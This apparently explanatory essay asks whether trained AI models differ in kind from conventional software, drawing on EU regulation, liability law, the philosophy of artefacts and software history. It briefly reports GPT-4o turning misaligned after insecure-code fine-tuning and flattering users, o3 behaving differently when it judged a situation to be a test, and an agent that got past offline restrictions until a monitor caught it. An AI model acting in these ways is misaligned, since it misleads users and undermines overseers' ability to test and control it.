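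Suppose a company sells a program that detects fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan for the change might require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images, and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. If the new version misses either target, the company doesn't release it. The company has to foresee the kind of change and know how to recognise a bad result, but it doesn't have to predict or explain the new weights. This is realistic for fractures because doctors can establish the right answers, but it would be much harder for a general chatbot.

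### When a modified model gets a new provider

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Providers must document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health or security, for example. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

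Many companies fine-tune models that someone else made, and the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

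A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10^25 calculations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on biology text used roughly 1/600 of the computing that would make an outsider the provider. Training any large model on the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would take negligible computing. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

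Computing is fairly easy to measure, and a company that uses a third of the original amount has probably changed the model substantially. But a small amount of training can also change behaviour widely, and the test doesn't detect that. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that providers can better foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but the insecure-code experiments make that doubtful.

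The rule is different when the original developer makes the change. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts, including after release, as part of the same model's life. If OpenAI made the flattering version of GPT-4o and its replacement from the same pretraining run, they would be the same model under this rule, however differently they behaved. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout its life, so this approach doesn't require the developer to have foreseen everything at release. It also avoids having to decide how much retraining makes a new model. A high-risk product built on the model could still need a new assessment after the developer updates the model.

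The one-third figure is in guidelines, not in the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave that figure in April 2026. Even so, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that companies remain unsure when a modifier becomes a provider.

### Who pays for the harm

Product liability law determines who compensates people harmed by a product, while safety rules apply even if no one is hurt. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024) replaces EU liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes no basic distinction between AI and other software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that both are products, whether customers download them or use them over the internet. Bare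 source code is not a product, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts will consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale and the effect of updates the maker controls, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market legally becomes its manufacturer.

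Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive removes this defence if the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from that software, an update to it, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else.

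The rule suits conventional software, for which a safety update is usually a patch. It also suits models that a company hosts itself, although updating a model may disturb its other behaviour. It fits published weights less well, because courts will have to decide whether a maker who can only offer a corrected file still has control.

A manufacturer can generally avoid liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it, though member states may limit this defence. An AI developer might try to use the defence for behaviour that no known test or interpretability tool could have found. But the directive's recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, and courts have not yet reconciled this with the defence.

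Under the directive, if technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption but may not be able to explain the system either.

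Member states have to write these rules into national law, but by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a later update or substantial modification may bring them under the new ones. Britain may follow the EU, since its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products too.

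### American courts and a draft bill

In the United States, state law and judges mostly determine whether software is a product. In the best-known case about a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech.

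In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. One alleged defect was the failure to check users' ages. An age check is conventional software, which engineers can plan, test and repair. The ruling gives less guidance on harm that comes only from the words a model produces, which is the hardest kind to foresee and fix. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case, no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it.

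The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, deals with the model's behaviour more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

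Liability for unintended actions doesn't depend on anyone having programmed the behaviour. A developer that can't predict what its model will do would still have to pay for the damage, which would give it a financial reason to test for longer, restrict what the model can access or delay its release.

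## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Lawmakers classify products to decide who must test them and who pays for harm, so the law can put a model in a new category even if it isn't a new kind of thing. Philosophers have tried to classify artefacts by what they are. They developed their tests with chairs, bridges and stone tools in mind, but people can apply the same tests to a trained model.

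Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, match faces and write text, and people wrote the rules for some of these by hand. The question of whether AI differs in kind from conventional software therefore makes sense only for trained models, and it matters most for large language models.

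### What philosophers ask of an artefact

The standard definition of an artefact comes from the philosopher Risto Hilpinen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets it out, people must make an artefact intentionally, by modifying some material, and for a purpose. Wood shavings are not artefacts because the carpenter did not mean to make them, and a stick thrown for a dog is not one because nobody modified it. The material need not be solid, and some philosophers count software as an abstract artefact. A trained model easily meets all three conditions. Ai2 meant to make Olmo 3, made it by adjusting 32 billion numbers, and wanted it to be able to reason.

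Hilpinen added a more revealing condition. According to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires that an artefact's existence and some of its properties depend on what its maker intended it to be. The maker's intention determines every answer the temperature program gives, to within a hundredth of a degree. It determines much less about ChatGPT, which OpenAI intended to be polite but did not intend to bring up goblins. Hilpinen has a separate category, "residue", for unintended by-products such as sawdust. But sawdust can be separated from what the carpenter makes, whereas the model's tendency to mention goblins was in the same weights as its politeness. By this test, a model is an ordinary artefact whose makers intended an unusually small share of its properties, which is a difference of degree.

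Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined artefacts more broadly. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he included corn and cattle, because people had shaped them for their own ends. He described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and how they are organised) and the outer environment in which it works. If the two suit each other, people can often predict how the artefact will behave from its purpose, without considering what is inside. Drivers can treat a bridge as a flat surface, for example, until it is overloaded and the properties of its materials start to matter.

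Models fit this description rather well. Anyone can predict that ChatGPT will try to answer a question about tax, because its purpose is to answer questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code was more like overloading the bridge, and the model's answers about enslaving humans came from its inner organisation, not its purpose. One difference is that engineers know the strength of steel before they overload it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi place language models in Simon's tradition, but note that they are messy statistical models, not the orderly systems of symbols and rules he had expected to build.

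Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, two Dutch philosophers of technology, hold that a technical artefact has a dual nature, consisting of a physical structure and a function that relates to what people want from it. A designer has to make the structure produce the function. In conventional software, the source code records how it does so. With a large model, people know the structure exactly and the function in outline, but they can't explain most of how the structure produces the function.

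In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly finds the same gap using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware it runs on. For a language model, researchers know the problem and the hardware, but only fragments of the procedure. Kelly argues that calling a model a pattern matcher is like calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved that particular valley. Kelly attributes the gap to people training these systems rather than designing their internal organisation.

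This is the largest difference that any of the tests reveals, but it doesn't make models a separate class of artefact. For Kroes and Meijers, an artefact must have a structure and a function, but nobody has to be able to explain how the two are linked. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

Some philosophers derive a thing's function from its history instead of its designer's intentions. Ruth Millikan argued that the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping is the reason hearts have persisted. If artefacts get their functions in the same way, a model's functions are whatever behaviours its training reinforced. Flattery would then be one of GPT-4o's functions, since users' ratings seem to have rewarded it, even though OpenAI's specification discouraged it. The two accounts rarely conflict this much for conventional programs,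 because programmers mostly keep code for the same purpose they wrote it for.

### Grapes and opacity

Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, doubts that artefacts have a clear boundary. A seedless grape still helps its plant spread, because people like eating the fruit and grow more vines from cuttings. Its biological function and its usefulness to people have become the same thing, even though it looks like a purely human product because it can no longer reproduce as wild grapes do. Sperber concludes that "artefact" has no scientifically useful definition, because intention, modification and function all vary by degree.

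The same is true of everyday objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a path between a kitchen and a vegetable garden. One family wears the path into the grass without meaning to, while another makes an identical one on purpose, and it is hard to see why only the second path should count as an artefact.

If Sperber is right, nobody can show that a model has crossed from one kind to another, and the slogan "grown, not built" reduces a long series of cases to two categories. Some distinctions can still be useful. Some philosophers of science accept kinds with fuzzy boundaries that depend partly on what people want to use the kinds for. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, in *Produced to Use* (2009), hope that a good account of the line between artefacts and natural objects would show what is at stake in drawing it. For anyone who has to maintain a model, the practical stake is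 whether the methods that work on other software will work on this.

Paul Humphreys came closest to addressing that question in his work on computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. His examples were conventional programs. No meteorologist can follow the arithmetic of a weather forecast from start to finish, although people wrote every equation in it.

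A large model is opaque in the first sense to everyone alive. Nobody has shown that it is opaque in the second, and progress on reading single neurons counts against assuming so. The meteorologist also knows that any line of the program that handles evaporation was written for that purpose. The model and the meteorologist's program therefore do differ by Humphreys's test, but research might one day shrink the difference. That makes it unlike the difference in kind between a stone and a grape, which no research could remove.

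### Programs found by search

People who think the difference is one of degree often begin with Karpathy's description of training as a search through possible programs. They point out that a compiler also produces numbers that nobody wrote, and that nobody calls its output a new kind of thing.

A compiler's output has to do what the source code specifies, though, and training has no source code for its output to match. A better example for this side is a program found by search. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which checks two positions in a list and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis described how he had evolved such networks by keeping the ones that sorted best, varying them and repeating. His best network for lists of 16 numbers needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best network designed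 by people. Hillis later wrote that he had studied sorting programs he had evolved and did not understand how they worked.

Anyone can check Hillis's sorting network completely, even though nobody wrote it and perhaps nobody can explain it. A theorem shows that if a sorting network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it will correctly sort every list of numbers. There are 2^16, or 65,536, lists of zeros and ones of length 16, and a computer can test them all in an instant.

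The example partly supports the view that the difference is one of degree, because it shows that using search to find a program does not by itself put the program beyond ordinary engineering. It also shows more precisely why language models are harder to check. "Helpful" has no definition to test against, as "sorted" does, and no theorem guarantees that testing 65,536 conversations would cover all possible ones.

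### Programs that outlive their authors

Large conventional programs can also become more than the people in charge of them can handle. In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important part of a program is a theory in its programmers' heads, rather than anything in its text. This theory lets them explain why each part is as it is and how to fit in something new.

Naur's evidence included a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend. The second group had the full source code, ample documentation and the first group's advice, but several of the changes it proposed ignored the compiler's existing facilities and added patches that would have wrecked its simple design. The first group spotted this at once and suggested easy alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's guidance,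 Naur could still see the original structure under additions that had made it useless. He thought a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that it's often better to start again than to try to revive it.

Engineers at a bank that runs forty-year-old code may face a similar problem. It makes little difference to someone inheriting such a program whether its theory was lost or never existed, but it does affect what anyone can do about it. The programmers who wrote Naur's compiler held its theory and could pass it on by working beside newcomers, so his second group only needed to learn it. No one at OpenAI ever held the theory of GPT-4o's weights, so interpretability researchers have nobody to ask and are trying to write it down for the first time.

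In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), an essay on why software stays hard to write, Fred Brooks argued that programs had become too complicated to specify accurately beforehand or to build without faults. He looked to living things, above all the brain, for a better model, and used the same phrase: "The secret is that it is grown, not built." He recommended getting a bare skeleton of the program running first, even if it did nothing useful, and then adding to it piece by piece.

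Brooks used the same words as Olah nearly forty years earlier, but he was describing a different process. In a program grown in Brooks's way, a person writes every piece, and others can read it. His essay weakens another part of the contrast more. Brooks thought the hardest part of making software was deciding exactly what to build, and that clients couldn't state their requirements fully until they had tried some versions. Conventional programs, then, don't usually start from a complete specification either. But by the time a payroll program works, somebody has decided how it handles overtime on a public holiday, and that decision is in the code. A model's makers have decided few such cases by the time training ends.

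### Changing anything changes everything

Machine learning had maintenance problems of its own long before chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, discusses systems that mixed ordinary code with fairly modest learned models, and sums up one problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Two inputs are enough to show it. Suppose a shop's daily sales follow

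sales = 2x + y

and that y is usually about equal to x. A model trained on both inputs learns the weights 2 and 1. If an engineer later removes y, because it costs too much to collect, and retrains the model, the weight on x becomes 3. The engineer never touched that weight. It changed because x now has to stand in for y as well, and on the unusual days when x and y differ, the forecasts will be wrong in a new way.

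People cite this work to show that there is nothing special about large language models, and they are right to the extent that the trouble over side effects existed ten years earlier, in systems with far fewer weights. But this shows only that large models are continuous with earlier learned systems, which nobody disputes, and not that they are continuous with written code. If anything, it suggests that the dividing line is between written code and learned systems, and that size only makes the trouble worse.

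### Code that few people read

The argument that has gained most force lately is that conventional software is becoming more like a trained model. Boris Cherny created Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI #149* (2026), a newsletter, quotes him as saying that in thirty days he added about 40,000 lines to the product and removed 38,000, and that the AI wrote every line. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need 133 hours for the additions alone, which is most of a working month.

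If nobody reads such code, no person has what Naur called a theory of it. Its owners know it by what it does in tests, as they know a model, and so do outsiders. When Google announced an operating system that its agents had written, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) responded in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* by stressing the importance of independent evaluation.

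AI-written code is still readable. If it charges a customer twice, an engineer or another agent can search for the line responsible, change it, and rerun the tests for everything else that uses it. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries were possible because a program's instructions have exact meanings, whoever wrote them. A team that has neglected to read its code could do so with time and money, but reading its model's weights would take discoveries that nobody has made.

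The cases differ from one another in four ways at least, and they do not line up neatly from most ordinary to most strange.

| | Did people write the behaviour? | Can anyone explain it? | Can anyone check every case? | Can anyone repair one part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old compiler without its authors | Yes | In part, with long study | Rarely | Yes, at growing cost to the design |
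| AI-written program | No, they gave instructions | Usually, if someone reads it | Sometimes, by proof | Usually |
| Hillis's sorting network | No, they chose the goal | Perhaps not | Yes | By trial, with a full recheck |
| Large language model | No, they chose data and rewards | Only in fragments | No | Seldom without side effects |

Each answer in the last row has a partial precedent in software, but the combination has none in the other rows. This gives some support for calling the difference one of kind, in a loose sense that allows fuzzy edges, because each answer makes the others more of a problem. Hillis could do without an explanation because he had a complete check, while Naur's second group had no complete check but could read the code.

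### Steam engines, wheat and aspirin

Outside software, people have often used things before they understood them. LeCun gave the steam engine as an example in his reply to Rahimi, and it has come up again in the debate over interpretability. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824, and others worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

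Carnot's central result, in modern form, is that no engine can turn more than this share of its heat into work:

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

The formula uses temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 20 °C (293), the limit on efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed roughly 1% at best. Although the formula doesn't describe an engine's parts, builders could use it to see how much room they had for improvement and that hotter steam would give them more.

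Researchers hope to get something very similar from a theory of training, and scaling laws already provide a little of it. Kelly also uses Carnot this way, as someone who established what a theory would have to explain before the theory existed. The comparison fails when something goes wrong. Engine builders did not understand heat, but they had designed every pipe and piston, so if an engine stopped they could look for the leak. Researchers know exactly what each operation in a model does, but they don't understand its parts. Even with a thermodynamics of training, OpenAI would not know which weights are responsible for the goblins.

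Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, argues that it is a mistake to group AI with cars and dishwashers. Ruby defines a technology as something people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs and irrigation canals but not wolves or natural rivers. Every part of a "built" technology such as a car is there for a reason its engineer could explain. Wheat and horses have been at least as important to human history, but nobody could have explained them in that way.

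The comparison is good on method. Early farmers kept the plants they liked and sowed their seed, knowing nothing about genes, much as training keeps whatever raises the score. It's also good on side effects. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few decades some of them had floppy ears and white patches as well. (Later researchers found that the foxes came from fur farms where people had already been breeding them, so selection for tameness may not explain all of it.)

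The comparison with breeding is weaker on almost everything to do with time and range. A breeder begins with a grass or a wild horse that already works and changes a few of its traits, while training begins with random numbers. People had hundreds of generations to learn what horses do when they are frightened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, when users had barely learned how the first one behaved. A model can also use the internet in ways its developers did not expect, which wheat cannot do. Farmers got from familiarity much of what engineers get from explanation, but people have little chance to become familiar with a model that changes every few months.

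Medicine is the comparison regulators know best. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but no one knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. Until then, doctors relied on experience and trials, and few people would say they should have waited for that explanation before prescribing it.

Prostaglandins contribute to pain and also protect the stomach lining, so aspirin relieves headaches and causes stomach bleeding by the same action, much as one weight in a neural network can affect two behaviours. Once chemists understood the mechanism, they could target it more narrowly, and they produced painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Understanding the mechanism helped chemists a great deal, but they still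 needed trials to test the drugs.

Chemists always knew the full structure of the aspirin molecule. They didn't understand how it acted on the body, which nobody made. With an AI model, the product itself is the complicated thing that nobody understands. Trials of aspirin also stay useful because the molecule doesn't change and next year's patients resemble last year's, whereas retraining changes a model and its users keep finding new uses for it. A tablet's chemistry is also the same inside a trial as outside one, while o3's behaviour depended in part on whether it classified the situation as a test.

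### Do the "normal technology" authors disagree?

The best-known case for a difference of degree is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

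The paper acknowledges that models are hard to understand, and gives the difficulty of validating complicated ones as one reason to expect slow adoption. It cites a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. That mistake would have been much easier to see in a rule that someone had written out.

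Their claim is about "the relationship between technology and society". They made this plainer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), where they say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Their core thesis is that a long chain of causes runs from a model's abilities to its effects on society. Harm and benefit come when people put a model to use, which gives them many chances to intervene. Limits on what an AI system can do should mostly lie outside it, where the system can't remove them by improving itself.

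They also think that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Even in forecasting the technology, though, someone can correctly predict that models will get much better at writing code without knowing which of them will develop a specific habit, such as mentioning goblins.

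Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They place themselves between those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading agents. They see making models behave well as only one of several defences, and think the most neglected is society's ability to absorb shocks.

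None of this contradicts what Amodei or Soares says about how people make a model, but they disagree about what follows from it. Soares infers that nobody can safely make a very capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people should put their effort into limits outside the model, which can be conventional software that engineers can read and even prove correct. The strength of that answer depends on how well the limits hold against a system whose makers can't list the ways it might try to get around them. The OpenAI agent that got past its offline restrictions in September 2026 provides some evidence for each side, because the restrictions failed but a separate monitor caught the agent.

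### A technology like print or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, like writing, print and libraries. They think it is a mistake to see such models as intelligent agents in the making. Because a model also reorganises information, it resembles markets and bureaucracies too. A price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number that a buyer can use without knowing any of them. A model similarly compresses a very large body of text, losing some of the information in the process.

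The first claim in "grown, not built" is that nobody wrote the model's behaviour. Farrell and colleagues would say that millions of people did. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. This is a fair correction to talk of alien creatures, but it does not mean that an engineer can trace a fault to a particular line of code. Farrell and Shalizi grant in *AI as Social Technology* that many details of how models work remain opaque.

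The description of models as cultural technologies fits pretraining better than the training that follows. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and keeps what earns reward, so what it learns need not summarise anything a person wrote. Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that making models larger would not turn them into agents. Since then, companies have trained models to work through long tasks by themselves, and Claude has tracked down the cause of crashes in Anthropic's own training jobs, which a library catalogue cannot do. One can call Claude a cultural technology because of where its knowledge came from, but that description no longer rules out that it is also an agent.

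Farrell and colleagues' comparison of large models with markets may be the most useful one for judging whether the difference is one of kind. Nobody decides the price of bread in a free market, and nobody can forecast it exactly or trace it fully to its causes. A government that fixes one price often disturbs others. Markets have much the same properties as large models, and people have lived with them for centuries. Amodei's phrase "unprecedented in the history of technology" looks too strong if a market counts as a technology, as it does for Farrell and colleagues.

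The novelty is then narrower. Unlike a market, a model is a single product that a firm makes, can copy exactly and sells access to by the month. Its maker chose to train it and can decide not to release it, so customers and courts expect of that maker what they expect of other manufacturers. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies controlled their earlier inventions with further institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that these came only after long and deliberate effort. Deposit insurance works even though no one can predict the next bank run, but it required governments to know what a bank was and who owned it. People already know that much about most large models.
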